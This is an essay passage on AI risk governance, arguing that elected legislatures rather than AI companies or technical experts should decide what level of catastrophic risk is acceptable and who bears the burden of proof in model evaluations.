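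Expertise in machine learning does not settle whether a risk is acceptable. Imagine that reviewers put the chance of a model contributing to a disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 10,000 per year. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, fewer than many widely accepted technologies cause. Some people would accept the risk if the model might speed up the search for new medicines. Others would reject it because the deaths would come all at once, or because the people at risk never agreed to it.

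The company currently makes this decision, although it profits and the public would bear much of the harm. Elected representatives have a better claim to decide because voters can remove them.

Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of AI development and limits on how far AI can speed up its own improvement. He also writes that pausing development would be neither feasible nor desirable. A legislature might agree, but it should not treat his view on pausing as a technical finding.

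Experts cannot keep their own values out of their work entirely. Calling a risk "very low" already suggests that it is tolerable, so reviewers should give a probability range where they can, or describe what would have to go wrong. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, would separate the two roles more strictly. Evaluation companies would provide a technical service, while government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the business would decide where to use it. He also warns that findings about frightening new abilities attract the most attention, which pressures evaluators to produce them. Televised hearings could easily add to that pressure.

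*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, makes the more basic objection that evaluations take the burden of proof away from AI companies. A reviewer's lack of time or access helps a developer that may release a model unless the reviewer finds something wrong, but it counts against a developer that has to show the model is safe. Legislators should choose openly who bears the burden of proof, because that choice can decide what happens to a model whenever the evidence is inconclusive.
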